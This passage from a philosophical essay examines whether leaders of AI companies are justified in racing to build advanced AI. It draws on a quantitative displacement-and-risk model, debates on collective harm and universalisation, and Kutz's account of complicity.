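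He does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own. When he imagines the AI industry with Anthropic and without it, he feels worse about the one without. Leading companies can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as setting good standards for testing, publishing credible evidence of danger and backing the right regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. (He rejects the argument that companies' choices are correlated, so that each should act as it wants all of them to act, because some competitors seem set on charging ahead whatever the others do.)

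Carlsmith is careful not to claim too much from this comparison. Without Anthropic, the people who now work there would still be in the industry, doing something else, perhaps something more useful. He distrusts any argument that relies on the company doing the right thing when doing so would cripple its business. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. This last doubt is serious because a company that behaves better than its rivals only when that doesn't threaten its business may not behave much better when the danger is greatest.

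### A hard line against risking lives

Other people reject the comparison. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Samin denied that bringing Anthropic to the front of the race had done more good than harm. In the argument that followed, one commenter said that some acts are wrong even when they seem to lead to slightly better results. The commenter gave the example of an assassin who is going to kill two people but offers to spare one if you kill the other. If you do it, the commenter said, you should still be prosecuted for murder, and likewise nobody should race to build something that is likely to wipe out humanity, even if they would be a little more careful than the next person.

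This critic thought consequences matter, but that people are so bad at predicting all the results of what they do that they get better results by sticking to some firm rules. A defender of Anthropic answered that people can disagree as much about which rules have the best results as about which acts do. He thought the rule against murder works because nearly everyone accepts it and everyone loses when it breaks down, whereas other AI companies would carry on if Anthropic stopped. The critic disagreed, arguing that if a company gave up a business worth billions because it did not want to cause human extinction, it would frighten a great many people, including employees of the companies that were still racing.

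Another participant thought people all over the world would riot if they really understood the danger, and that nobody would be calmed by hearing that one more company had added only a little to the risk others had already created. Someone replied that people had not rioted against the makers of nuclear weapons. That is a fair point about how people behave, but it does not show that they would have been wrong to object.

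The assassin case is a poor model for the lesser-evil claim, because in it one person dies so that a different person can live. If a careful company really did take a careless one's place and halve the risk, the same eight billion people would be safer, and each would have a reason to be glad of it. A surgeon operating on a dying patient is a closer comparison, but the surgeon asks the patient first and can show that the operation usually helps. An AI leader has not asked the people he puts at risk. The case for the hard line is strongest if he also can't show that his company makes them safer, because a firm rule protects everyone from people who talk themselves into dangerous things with faulty calculations.

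### Fifteen per cent against thirty

One participant in Samin's thread put numbers on the lesser-evil claim. Suppose someone at Anthropic thinks the chance of catastrophe is 15% if Anthropic builds AI that matches human abilities across the board, and 30% if another company does. Anthropic would then seem to halve the risk by building it. Another participant replied that this holds only if Anthropic builds it first and the other companies don't build it afterward, and that by default they will.

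Let d be the probability that the careful company displaces the rival, meaning that its system gets built and the rival's never does. The risk without the careful company is 30%. If it enters, the risk is 15% with probability d and 30% with probability 1 − d, which comes to

15d + 30(1 − d) = 30 − 15d.

So entering lowers the risk by 15d percentage points. But a new competitor may also speed up the race and leave less time for safety work. If this adds x points, the total risk is 30 − 15d + x, and entering lowers it only when 15d is greater than x. If d is 20%, entering lowers the total risk only if x is less than 3.

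The 15 in this formula is the gap between the two companies' risks, and a leader could easily be wrong about it. If his own system would carry a 25% risk, the gap shrinks to 5 points, and entering has to add much less risk.

| Chance of displacing the rival (d) | Most that entering can add if the gap is 15 points | Most that entering can add if the gap is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 points | 0.25 points |
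| 20% | 3 points | 1 point |
| 50% | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 100% | 15 points | 5 points |

Besides speed, x should include the added risk from having two dangerous systems instead of one, which may happen if the careful company fails to displace its rival. If their risks are independent, the chance that both are safe is 0.85 × 0.70, or 59.5%, so the joint risk is 40.5%. That is 10.5 points more than the rival would have created alone. If this happens whenever displacement fails, and d is 20%, the total risk is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 40.5, or 35.4%. The careful company has then raised the risk above the rival's 30%, even if it has not sped anyone up. It would need to displace the rival more than 41% of the time to avoid adding risk. If the two systems would fail for the same reasons, the second one adds less risk, and possibly none.

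Other effects reduce x. Another participant in the thread, who hoped Anthropic would succeed, put the world's spending at $200 billion on building more capable AI and only $0.1 billion on safety. A company that raised the first to $210 billion and the second to $1 billion would increase work on capabilities by 5% and work on safety tenfold. If safety research helps everyone who reads it, such a company could lower the risk without displacing anybody, and x would be negative. The figures are the participant's own, and the argument assumes that rivals will use the research and won't raise their own spending in response. The second assumption looks doubtful in a race.

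The break-even test is about joining the race, but most AI leaders joined years ago. The effects of leaving now may differ from those of never joining. Leaving can't undo any speed a company has already added to the race, and its researchers might go straight to a more careless rival. But an exit would be much bigger news than a decision never to start. Whether a leader was right to join therefore doesn't settle whether they should stay or leave now.

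### What evidence there is

Several kinds of evidence would help to settle d and x:

- whether a new company takes researchers, chips and customers away from less careful ones, or adds to the total
- whether any company has dropped or delayed a dangerous system because a safer one already existed
- how long it takes rivals to match a new system, since a lead of a few weeks displaces nobody
- whether rivals bring forward their releases, or raise more money, after one company's launch
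- how much later an important method would have appeared without the company that introduced it
- whether rivals copy a careful company's safety practices, and keep them up when they become expensive

The first three bear mainly on d and the others on x. Checking the gap between 15% and 30% would also require independent tests of how safe each company's systems are.

The evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. One participant in the LessWrong exchange pointed to o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. Many people had been experimenting with the idea, but in his account everyone else invested heavily in it only after OpenAI showed that it worked. He guessed that dangerous AI would arrive five to ten years later if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped. Another participant thought that much of the progress came from a few people whose ideas were unpopular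 until they worked. He doubted that someone else would have come up with OpenAI's GPT models a month later if the researcher Alec Radford had not pursued them. If they are right, someone else would often have built the same thing, but much later, and that delay matters if safety research needs time.

Some evidence supports the other side. A machine-learning expert in the same exchange had stopped working to make AI more capable about ten years earlier, and found it very hard to say whether this had changed anything. Carlsmith reports that Anthropic took costly steps to avoid pushing the frontier, which would have kept x down. But he also notes that Anthropic later gave up this reluctance, and that its researchers had helped to speed up progress, for example through Amodei's work on early GPT models.

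This suggests that x is well above zero for a company that sets the pace. The evidence for a high d is weaker still. Carlsmith names no rival that gave up a system because Anthropic had built a safer one, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are all still competing years after Anthropic entered the field. That doesn't prove that d is low, because a careful company might still be the first to build the system that matters most, and might use its lead well. But a leader who claims that his company keeps out someone worse has little evidence for it so far.

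### A leader as judge of his own company

The head of a company is badly placed to estimate these numbers, most obviously because of money. Carlsmith worried that shares in Anthropic would make him less willing to push for things that hurt its business, and planned to live so that he could afford for them to lose their value. He also worried that working there would change his views, because a company can be an echo chamber and people absorb the opinions of those around them. A chief executive usually has far more at stake than a new employee, and many of the people around him owe him their jobs.

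He also sees how hard his own safety staff work and how sincerely they worry, but as an outsider he sees little of this at rival companies, so he may underrate his rivals even if he is trying to be fair. And because he can never find out how things would have gone without him, he may never see anything that corrects him if he overrates d, whereas a doctor who overrates a treatment will eventually see her patients fail to recover.

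A leader may wrongly think his rivals' systems are riskier than his own, and his rivals may all make the same mistake about his. If two leaders each put the risk at 15% for his own system and 30% for the other's, they can't both be right, but fear of the other will make both race, and neither may displace the other. Several of the leading companies did begin because their founders distrusted whoever was ahead. People who think themselves unusually careful are also more likely to start such a company. The belief that one is safer than one's rivals is therefore common among AI leaders whether or not it is true of any of them, so the fact that a leader holds it is very little evidence that it is true of him.

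All this matters more here than in most business decisions because the risk that entering removes is so close in size to the risk it adds. With d at 20% and x at 2 points, entering lowers the risk by one point. If d is really 10%, entering raises it by half a point. A fairly small error in the direction a leader would like is therefore enough to make a harmful decision look beneficial.

Williams noticed that people demand little evidence for a remote effect when it supports the conclusion they already consider respectable. He wrote that some of these effects are so implausible that nobody would accept them otherwise. Among people who build AI, the respectable conclusion is that careful people should build it first. A leader who wanted to guard against this bias could say in advance what result would make him stop, ask people with no shares in his company to estimate d and x, and publish what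 they found. If he has done none of this, he is open to blame for the way he decided, even if his company turns out to have made the world safer.

George had better grounds than an AI leader does for believing that someone worse would take his place. He did not want the job, and he was relying on the older chemist, who knew the other candidate. An AI leader usually wants the job, and he has to rely on his own judgment of how bad his replacement would be.

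## Reasons to hold back that do not depend on making a difference

The arguments from Kagan and Glover give a leader a reason to stop only if stopping would change something. It would change nothing if rivals would do the same work just as fast and just as carefully. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, calls this pre-emption and points out that it can cancel the effect of even a very large contribution. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, for example, firms need permits to emit carbon dioxide and can buy them from each other. If a household cuts its emissions, its suppliers need fewer permits, other firms buy the spare ones, and total emissions stay about the same. Kagan's argument from small chances doesn't apply here, because there is no chance that the cut prevents any harm. Venkatesh doubts that pre-emption is ever complete for emissions, and it probably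 isn't complete in AI either. But some arguments are meant to show that people can have a reason to hold back even when pre-emption is complete.

Two invented companies will help to test them. Aster has two rivals, and each would stop building more powerful systems if it could be sure that both of the other companies were stopping. Neither has that assurance, so if Aster stopped tomorrow they would carry on and fill its place. Birch also has two rivals, but they would carry on whatever anyone else did. Neither Aster nor Birch can change anything by stopping alone, but Aster belongs to a group that could stop together. (If Aster's rivals would follow it without any assurance, its exit would make a difference, and its leader could not use the no-difference argument in the first place.)

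### Helping without making a difference

A common reply to the no-difference argument is that people should do their fair share. According to the philosopher Garrett Cullity, if a group ought to achieve something, it is unfair for one member to leave the work to the others. Nefsky criticizes this argument in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. Cullity himself accepts that it applies only once other people have started doing their share, because until then nobody is taking advantage of anyone. No leading AI company has left the race, so a leader who carries on is not taking advantage of others' restraint.

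Her other, more fundamental objection uses a case in which some people have to push a car up a hill. One of them, called Small, has a rare condition that leaves him with the muscles of a two-year-old. However hard he pushes, the car goes no faster and the others find it no easier. Nefsky thinks pushing can't be Small's fair share of the work, because it does none of the work. If he wants to be fair, he should find something useful to do instead.

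She makes the same objection to explanations that rely on taking part in what a group does, including Kutz's. Suppose a torturer turns the dial up one notch for fifty dollars, after learning that one notch makes no difference to the victim. It is hard to say that he intends to do his part in the torture. If expressing support for what a group is doing counted as taking part, people who want to help thirsty men could wear a T-shirt supporting the rescue instead of giving any water.

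Nefsky thinks we need to show that one person's act is useful, and that it can be useful without making a difference. Nefsky describes such an act as making progress towards a change in the outcome, even though it won't by itself decide which outcome occurs. In Nefsky's example, a woman votes for Hillary Clinton. If someone tells her that one vote won't change the result, she may say instead that she is voting out of duty or to show support. But Nefsky thinks she was right at first, when she saw her vote as real progress towards a Clinton win.

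Roughly, her test is whether the outcome might still fail to happen, at least partly because too few people act in the relevant way. Parfit's thirsty men are an example. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water they can put in a cart, and the water in the cart will be shared among ten thousand men in a desert. One pint gives each man only an extra drop, which he won't notice. But the men may stay thirsty because too few people give water, so each pint can help until the cart holds all the water they need.

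The same test applies to harm. A company's work can help to cause a catastrophe if there is still a chance that too few companies will do such work for the catastrophe to happen. Aster's work passes this test, since its rivals might yet get the assurance they need and stop. Its leader therefore has a reason not to contribute, although his stopping alone would change nothing. If Birch's rivals are certain to do enough dangerous work without it, Birch's work fails the test, and Nefsky's account gives its leader no reason to stop.

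Critics doubt that this kind of help matters even when the test is met. If the men feel the same with or without my pint, it is fair to ask what it has done for them. *What Is the Point of Helping?* argues that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that any reason we have to help can't be the one she identifies. Hindriks holds in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands* that people have a duty to contribute only if they can raise the probability of the outcome enough.

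A defender of Nefsky could answer that the men's relief must have a source, and the pints of water are the only one. This answer works well for ten thousand tiny contributions but less well for three large companies. Aster's work is large enough to matter, and its exit changes nothing only because others would replace it. Nefsky did not design her account for that problem.

### If every leader reasoned the same way

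Universalising a justification means considering what would happen if everyone acted on it. If a rival's racing justifies one company in racing, it must also justify any other company in the same position. But if all of them act on that justification, they create the race that each uses to justify its own racing. On this view, a leader should not rely on a justification that becomes true when everyone acts on it.

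In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company, OpenMind, that in 2080 creates Emma, a whole-brain emulation, which is a computer system that copies the workings of a human brain. OpenMind deceives her, alters her goals and makes her suffer to make her safe and useful. It might argue that treating her well would take longer and let less ethical rivals capture the market. Bradley and Saad call this defence "perversely self-fulfilling", because if every company relied on it, they would increase the competition they all fear, and they would have less to fear if they all ignored it.

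Bradley and Saad also say that OpenMind, as the front runner, has a special burden to avoid contributing to the race. They are writing about the mistreatment of an artificial mind, not a danger to humanity, but AI leaders who say that a less careful rival would get there first are using the same defence. Bradley and Saad grant that being self-fulfilling may not be enough to make this defence unacceptable.

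*What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (Pinkert 2015) describes a case that gives one reason for doubt. Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river. Each factory has 100 workers, and another 100 people downstream fish for a living. Waste from either factory would kill all the fish. A factory that produces cleanly while the other pollutes will go out of business. The table shows how many of the 300 people keep their livelihoods.

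| | Ben produces cleanly | Ben pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann produces cleanly | 300 | 100 |
| Ann pollutes | 100 | 200 |

If everyone produced cleanly, everyone would keep their livelihood. So under a rule that people should do what would be best if everybody did it, Ann should produce cleanly even if she knows that Ben will pollute. That would put her 100 workers out of a job without saving any fish. Pinkert calls such verdicts reckless.

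Under Immanuel Kant's version of universalisation, you must be able to will that everybody act on your maxim, meaning the principle behind your act. This version has a different weakness because, as Nefsky points out, whether you pass can depend on how we describe the maxim. Someone who keeps her pint could consistently will that everyone do so, as she is not one of the thirsty men. She could not will that nobody help people in need, but that describes her maxim only if her pint would help. An AI leader can also choose how to describe his maxim. He can replace "race", a terrible principle for everyone to follow, with "race while the others race, and stop if they will stop". The second principle is much better, but a whole industry could follow it and still go on racing.

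But the point about self-fulfilling reasons can also be a claim about how fear spreads among companies, which doesn't depend on a rule about what everyone should do. Aster's rivals race partly because they expect Aster to race. When Aster's leader cites their racing as his reason for racing, he leaves out his part in causing it, and that weakens his justification even if he would gain nothing by stopping alone.

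This isn't true of Birch, whose rivals are not racing because of anything it does. Its leader is right about them. He may still have a special burden if Birch is the front runner. If it were six months ahead and spent three months on extra safety tests, it would still be ahead, so fear of being overtaken can't justify skipping the tests.

### Being ready to stop

Pinkert's own proposal starts from a version of the factory case in which Ann and Ben would each pollute even if the other produced cleanly, and both know this. Whoever stopped polluting would only destroy 100 jobs, so neither can improve anything by acting differently. Pinkert agrees that both act rightly, but he thinks something must be morally wrong, because together they have needlessly ruined the fishing community. He finds the fault in the fact that each would still have polluted if the other had produced cleanly.

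So Pinkert adds a requirement. People should do what has the best results given what others actually do, and they should also be ready to do what would be best if others acted differently. If Ann and Ben both meet this requirement, they both produce cleanly. If they don't get the best result, at least one of them is at fault. If Ann could have improved matters by producing cleanly, she acted wrongly. If she couldn't, because Ben would have polluted anyway, then Ben wasn't ready to produce cleanly if she did. Pinkert extends this proof to any number of people, as long as they know the relevant facts and would still know them if others had acted differently.

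Under this requirement, people who are ready to do their part are not to blame for those who aren't. If Ann would produce cleanly whenever Ben did, but Ben pollutes regardless, she acts rightly by polluting too, and Pinkert finds no fault with her. Ben acts wrongly in the ordinary sense, because if he had produced cleanly, Ann would have too, and all 300 people would have kept their livelihoods.

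Ann may have to choose without seeing what Ben does. If p is the probability that he will produce cleanly, she can expect 300p + 100(1 − p) people to keep their livelihoods if she produces cleanly, and 100p + 200(1 − p) if she pollutes. Producing cleanly is better when p is above one third. At a lower p, two people who would both gladly cooperate may end up polluting. Pinkert answers that they should talk first if they can, because two people who are ready to cooperate will agree to produce cleanly and then do it.

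His most realistic case is about rival arms dealers. A rich warlord buys a fixed number of weapons for child soldiers and will pay almost any price. If one dealer refuses to sell, another gets the business and the children get just as many guns. Pinkert says a dealer does not act wrongly by offering her weapons if the others are offering far more than the warlord needs. But she must be ready to refuse if enough of the others refuse, and she should let them know it. She could sign a contract not to supply him if a certain number of dealers sign it too, but the simplest way to show that she is ready is to refuse now.

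Most people would say that the dealer should refuse anyway, and they may well be right. Pinkert is adding to a theory that judges acts by their results, so he has no other grounds for calling the sale wrong. Someone who rejects his verdict on the dealer could also reject the idea that a ready leader of an AI company may go on building.

Campbell and Torpman (2024), in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, summarise another objection to making readiness a duty. Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen argue that appeals to a cooperative stance risk changing the subject. The stance must actually influence other people, not just be able to, and someone whose stance influences others is no longer in the situation that caused the problem. Even then, they say, the stance may not be a duty if it has realistic downsides.

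Pinkert can answer part of this. He treats readiness to cooperate as a matter of good character, and good character doesn't have to improve the outcome. A factory owner who would ruin 100 families without needing to doesn't care enough about them, even if she never gets the chance to show it. But he admits that he has not fully justified the further duty to tell others about this readiness. Telling them could be burdensome and pointless if they have no interest in cooperating.

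For Aster, the duty to let others know matters most. If its leader is ready to stop and can prove it, his rivals get part of the assurance they need. He could publicly offer to stop if both of them verifiably stop. That would commit him to nothing until they agreed, so he would give up far less than by leaving the race. If he isn't ready to stop, or doesn't say that he is, he helps to keep the race going.

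Birch's leader should also be ready to stop. On Pinkert's view, he may keep racing while his rivals refuse to stop, but he is at fault if he would race even without them. Pinkert says that fault in his sense doesn't imply blame. But if others knew that someone would endanger everybody even without the excuse of a rival, they could fairly resent that attitude.

### Choosing for everyone like you

According to the argument from correlated choice, a leader should choose the policy that he wants everyone who reasons like him to follow. If two leaders think alike and have the same evidence, their decisions may match even though neither affects the other, just as two calculators of the same make give the same answer to the same sum. A leader who decides to race then has reason to expect that the other has decided to race too.

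The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows how much correlation this needs. Let s be the probability that the other company makes the same choice as yours, whichever you make. Holding back is then worth 3s + 1(1 − s) and racing is worth 2s + 4(1 − s), so holding back is worth more when s is above three quarters. A leader could therefore have a reason to hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the rival does. In the assurance game, s only has to be above one half.

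Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because they think a choice should depend on what it causes, not on what it is evidence of. On their view, the other leader has decided or soon will, and my choice won't change his, so in a prisoner's dilemma I do better by racing whether he races or holds back.

Carlsmith does not rely on that reply, and grants for the sake of argument that a company should follow the policy it wants all suitably similar companies to follow. He objects that some competitors have beliefs, values and intentions that suggest they would "charge ahead regardless of what anyone else does". Because they do not reason like a company that would prefer a joint stop, that company's decision is no evidence of what they will decide. He considers the reply that the company should follow the policy these competitors would adopt if they had better values, but finds this less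 natural. He is not against restraint in general, and his *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats it as one of three main factors in developing advanced AI safely.

The strength of Carlsmith's objection depends on what one determined competitor can do. In the earlier example of three companies that each create an independent 2% risk, if two like-minded companies stopped and nobody took their place, the joint risk would fall from 5.9% to 2%, even if the third continued. So the correlation can matter without including every company. But if the third company took over all the work the other two gave up, nothing would be gained, and the objection would succeed.

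It clearly succeeds for Birch, whose rivals would race no matter how its leader reasoned. For Aster the argument has some force, because its rivals are in the same position and want the same assurance. They may even be racing for the same reason, that the others will race anyway. The more leaders rely on that reason, the more likely their choices are to be correlated. But people are much less alike than calculators, and nobody has measured how closely the decisions of AI leaders match, so it would be rash to stop on this argument alone.

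### Rivals who will not stop

Only Pinkert's requirement holds in full for Birch, and under it the leader must be willing to stop but need not actually stop. Carlsmith, who doesn't want Anthropic to shut down on its own, similarly thinks it should be ready to take part in the right sort of joint restraint.

There may also be a case for restraint that requires little sacrifice. The philosopher Dale Jamieson argues that people should cut their own contribution to environmental damage whatever others do, because constantly checking what others do makes people cynical and leads to failure. Pinkert finds this plausible for small sacrifices, such as driving a smaller car. He finds it less plausible when acting alone requires a large sacrifice, and he expects institutions to have less trouble with cynicism than individuals do. So Jamieson's argument might give Birch's leader a reason to accept a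 small delay, but hardly a reason to close the company.

All of this assumes that the leader knows his rivals would never stop. If the leaders of Aster and its two rivals each believed that he was in Birch's position, all three would race, even though they would have stopped together. Pinkert suggests that such a mistake can excuse someone who had good grounds for it, but not someone who was negligent about finding out what the others would do. A leader who has never asked can't claim to know that his rivals would carry on. In an interview that a reader quoted under Carlsmith's post, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, described how he would find out. If he ran an AI company and could not tell whether its system was dangerous, he would ask people who knew the other companies whether they would stop too if his company paused, or laugh and carry on.

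## Kutz's account of complicity and what rivals in a race share

A leader who cannot change an outcome may still be complicit in it, meaning he shares responsibility for a wrong because he took part in it. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) argues that anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for it in some form. If Kutz is right, a leader cannot clear himself just by showing that his rivals would have caused a catastrophe without him. To judge whether he is complicit, we also need to know what he took part in and with whom.

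### The bombing of Dresden

Kutz's main case is the Allied firebombing of the German city of Dresden in 1945. In his account, as summarized in the blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, about 1,000 planes with 8,000 crewmen started a firestorm that probably killed 35,000 civilians in one night and did nothing to bring victory closer. The historian Knapp puts the number of dead at 25,000. Thousands more people planned the raid or supported it from the ground. Just as many people would have died if 999 planes had flown, so each airman can truthfully say that he made no difference and had no control over the outcome.

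Kutz thinks that two assumptions most people make about accountability fail when people act together. The first is that people are accountable for a harm only if their own act made a difference to it. The second is that they are accountable only if they could have controlled whether it happened. If both assumptions are correct, no crewman is accountable for the firestorm.

### Doing one's part

Suppose you and a friend are having a picnic. You buy the wine and she buys the cheese. Each of you has what Kutz calls a participatory intention, "an intention to do my part of a collective act" (quoted in Lawson 2011, *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*). It combines one person's task (buying the wine) with the group's goal (the picnic). You alone bought the wine, so Kutz calls you the exclusive author of that purchase. You are both inclusive authors of the picnic, because each of you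 can say "we did it".

Other philosophers think acting together takes more than this. According to Michael Bratman, two people share an intention only if each knows about the other's intention and holds his own partly because of it. In Margaret Gilbert's example, two people out for a walk together match their pace, and each watches for hints that the other would like to turn. Kutz agrees that many joint activities are like this, but he doesn't think they all have to be. He requires only that people act on participatory intentions with overlapping goals, meaning that at least one outcome would satisfy everyone. If you would be happy to picnic in the park or by the river, and your friend would be happy with the park or her garden, your goals overlap because the park would suit you both.

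Kutz makes his definition this broad for moral reasons. A stricter one would let off employees who say they were only doing their jobs, as well as members of a crime syndicate that deliberately keeps each of them from knowing what the others do.

His Complicity Principle has two parts. The first, on the basis of accountability, holds that a person is accountable for what others do if he intentionally takes part in the wrong they do or the harm they cause. The second, on its object, holds that he is accountable for everything the group does together, regardless of how much difference he made. Each airman is therefore accountable for the whole firestorm, not just the bombs from his own plane.

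It doesn't follow that they all deserve the same response. Kutz treats taking part as a threshold. Once a person has crossed it, what he owes and what others may say to him depend on his relationship to the victims and on whether he did the harm directly or only helped. According to the blog post, nobody should accuse a single airman of homicide. But the airman has a lasting connection to Dresden that a man who spent the war in Iowa does not have, and he ought to feel regret and examine his own conduct. Something would be wrong with him if he said he didn't care because the same number of people would have died without him.

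### Does complicity need a causal contribution?

The legal philosopher John Gardner thinks Kutz is too quick to drop the requirement that an accomplice causally contribute to the wrong. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), he argues that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without contributing to it. A man who hires a hitman is an accomplice because he makes a difference through what the hitman does. Gardner accepts that someone who lends a burglar tools can be complicit even if the burglar would have got in without them, provided the tools helped. If they had no effect on the burglar at all, the lender only tried to be an accomplice, which may be a different wrong.

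A contribution can be a cause without making a difference, as Petersson's account of the two gunmen suggests. An airman whose bombs set fire to a street helped cause the firestorm, even if the city would have burned without him. Someone who accepts this can blame the airmen without relying on Kutz's principle.

Kutz replied to Gardner in *Causeless complicity* (2007). One of his examples is an 1894 Alabama case about a judge named Tally, whose brothers-in-law had set out to kill a man called Ross. Someone sent Ross a telegram to warn him, and Tally telegraphed the operator to tell him not to deliver it. The brothers-in-law killed Ross. Nobody could show that the warning would have saved him, but the court held that anyone who deprives a victim of "a single chance of life" is guilty. Kutz agrees with the verdict but denies that it rests on causation, since Ross might well have died anyway.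 In his view, it is enough that Tally's act could have contributed to the murder and that Tally meant it to.

This disagreement matters less for a risk than for a harm that has already happened. Nobody knows yet whose system, if anybody's, will cause a catastrophe. Like Tally, a leader who adds to the danger reduces other people's chances of survival. Gardner could call this a causal contribution to the risk, and Kutz could call it a possible contribution to the harm. They would disagree mainly about a leader whose work adds nothing because others have already made the catastrophe certain.

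Gardner also discusses an arms dealer who says that somebody else would make the sale if he didn't. The dealer's sales prevent the ones his competitors would have made. According to Gardner, he can't cancel one against the other, because he has to answer for his own sales in a way he doesn't have to answer for theirs. He can try to justify his sales by pointing to the ones he prevents, but only if he sells in order to prevent them. So an AI leader can make the lesser-evil claim only if he has a careless rival and is building in order to keep that rival out.

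Jensen (2018), in *Complicity and the responsibility dilemma*, argues that an intention with no effect is not enough to make anyone liable. In his imaginary bank robbery, J agrees to be the look-out, knowing that the gang plans to kill the witnesses, but she falls asleep. Two witnesses die, and the robbery would have gone ahead without her. Most people would say that J shares the responsibility. Jensen replies that she probably did have an effect, because the others were more confident with a look-out in place. He then changes the case so that everyone knows beforehand that J will be asleep, and her presence encourages nobody. J no longer seems to have any real part in the robbery, and if we still blame her, it is probably because she didn't call the police.

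His other case is a firing squad in which five gang members shoot an innocent prisoner, but one rifle happens to contain a practice round. The person holding it is guilty of something even though she fired no bullet. Jensen says this is because she expected to fire one, so she attempted murder and posed a threat. He thinks we would judge her very differently if she had known her rifle was harmless.

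Kutz's defenders can answer that Jensen is asking when it is permissible to kill someone to save others, and justifying that takes far more than showing that the person deserves blame. In an example from Bazargan-Forward (2017), a woman joins a murderous gang but sleeps through its robbery, as she had planned. She could still deserve some reproach. Bazargan-Forward's *Complicity* grants that causation can explain the typical cases of complicity in law but argues that there is still room for genuine complicity. This dispute does little to help the leader of a major AI company, because Jensen accepts that causing a risk of harm is enough. Unlike the sleeping woman, a leader who trains systems he believes to be dangerous takes an active part.

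### Jobs, intentions and knowledge

People can deny that they intend what their organisation does. One of Kutz's examples is Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings. The US Defense Department funds her university laboratory, and the technology she works on will probably end up in weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she cannot plausibly go on seeing it any other way. He says much the same about an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe his company puts some of them in land mines.

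Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, objects that this relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they never feel any conflict. She would look at Miriam's job instead. A basketball player can break a rule and still be a player, but if he rejects the rules altogether, he stops being one. Similarly, a professional role can depend on the principles of the organisation that created it. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the Nazi SS, whose position depended on the principles of the SS however he saw himself.

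On Pauer-Studer's view, a safety researcher at an AI company may have a part in the race even if she sincerely believes she doesn't, because her part also depends on what her job does in the company. If the company releases a system only after her team has approved it, her work is part of the release. This doesn't make her work wrong, since her team might also be the only people who can stop a dangerous release. A chief executive has less room to deny his part in the race, because he usually helped to choose the company's aims.

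Lawson would replace intention with knowledge. He holds that people are to blame for a collective harm if they knowingly take part in it, whether or not they succeed in contributing to it. He thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to what counts as a genuine joint action. On his view, the engineer can't excuse himself by saying he never meant to do his part in making land mines. But nearly everybody knowingly takes part in some collective harm, such as by driving a car, so Lawson's principle needs a way to separate serious complicity from trivial complicity.

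### Inside one company

The head of an AI company intends to do his part in what it does, since he sets the goals, hires the people and tells them what to work on. It is much less clear that he and his staff are doing something wrong together. The raid on Dresden was meant to burn the city, whereas the people at an AI company are trying to build a powerful system that works safely. They would see a catastrophe as a terrible failure, and none of them intends to do his part in causing one.

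The criminal law of complicity doesn't fit this situation well. According to Kutz, most American courts require an accomplice to want the crime to succeed, while in the United Kingdom it can be enough that he knows he is helping. An AI leader may know only that there is a risk. Kutz discusses a similar case, that of the American government lawyers who wrote memoranda after September 2001 to clear the way for harsh interrogations. Soldiers later abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, which the lawyers had not intended but could have foreseen. Holding them liable as accomplices would mean accepting recklessness in place of intention. Kutz sees strong arguments against that in general, but he thinks that if it is ever justified, it is justified for these lawyers, because the risks were very large and military lawyers had clearly pointed them out. AI leaders who signed a public warning about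 extinction knew of a far larger danger.

We can make a moral judgment before the law changes, because taking a risk can itself be wrong, as it is for a drunk driver who gets home safely. Suppose a company runs coaches over a mountain pass with brakes that have a 1% chance of failing on each trip. The owner, the mechanic who signs the papers and the driver all want the passengers to arrive safely. They are still doing something wrong together, because each intends to do his part in running coaches that none of them should be running.

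An AI company is like the coach company if it imposes a risk that nothing justifies. Its leader is then accountable for what the whole company does, although he never wanted a catastrophe. But Kutz's principle cannot show that the risk is unjustified. If the company makes everybody safer by keeping out a more careless one, there may be no wrong for its staff to be complicit in. So the principle doesn't answer the arguments about marginal risk and replacement. It also adds little to the case against the leader, who is already responsible for his own decisions. It matters more for his employees, because under it they can't excuse themselves by saying that each of their parts was too small to count.

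A leader might try to avoid the charge by describing the joint project differently, for example as making AI safe. Pauer-Studer points out that we can't let people accused of complicity choose the description, because they will choose a flattering one. If most of the staff work on making the company's systems more capable and selling them, that work is part of the project too.

### Between rivals

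Competing companies don't seem to have a joint project. If OpenAI's goal is for OpenAI to build the first system far more capable than any human, and Google's goal is for Google to build it, no outcome would satisfy both. Kutz's account also requires each to intend to do its part in something they do together, so a broader hope they may share, such as that AI will cure diseases, is not enough. Two scientists who separately look for a cure for the same disease hope for the same thing, but neither is doing her part in a joint search.

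Rivalry doesn't always prevent people from acting together. Two chess players can't both win, but each intends to play a game with the other. Suppose two men agree to race their cars through a town, and one of them kills a pedestrian. On Kutz's account, the other is complicit in the death because they were racing together.

One test of whether competitors are acting together is what they would lose if the others dropped out. A chess player whose opponent went home would have no game, and the young men would have no race. But if all of an AI leader's rivals gave up, he would probably be delighted to have more time and less competition. In that respect the companies are more like two strangers speeding to get the last place on a ferry, each of whom would be happier if the other's car broke down. So the AI race does not look like a joint act in Kutz's sense, even though the companies watch each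 other closely and could not have a race without one another.

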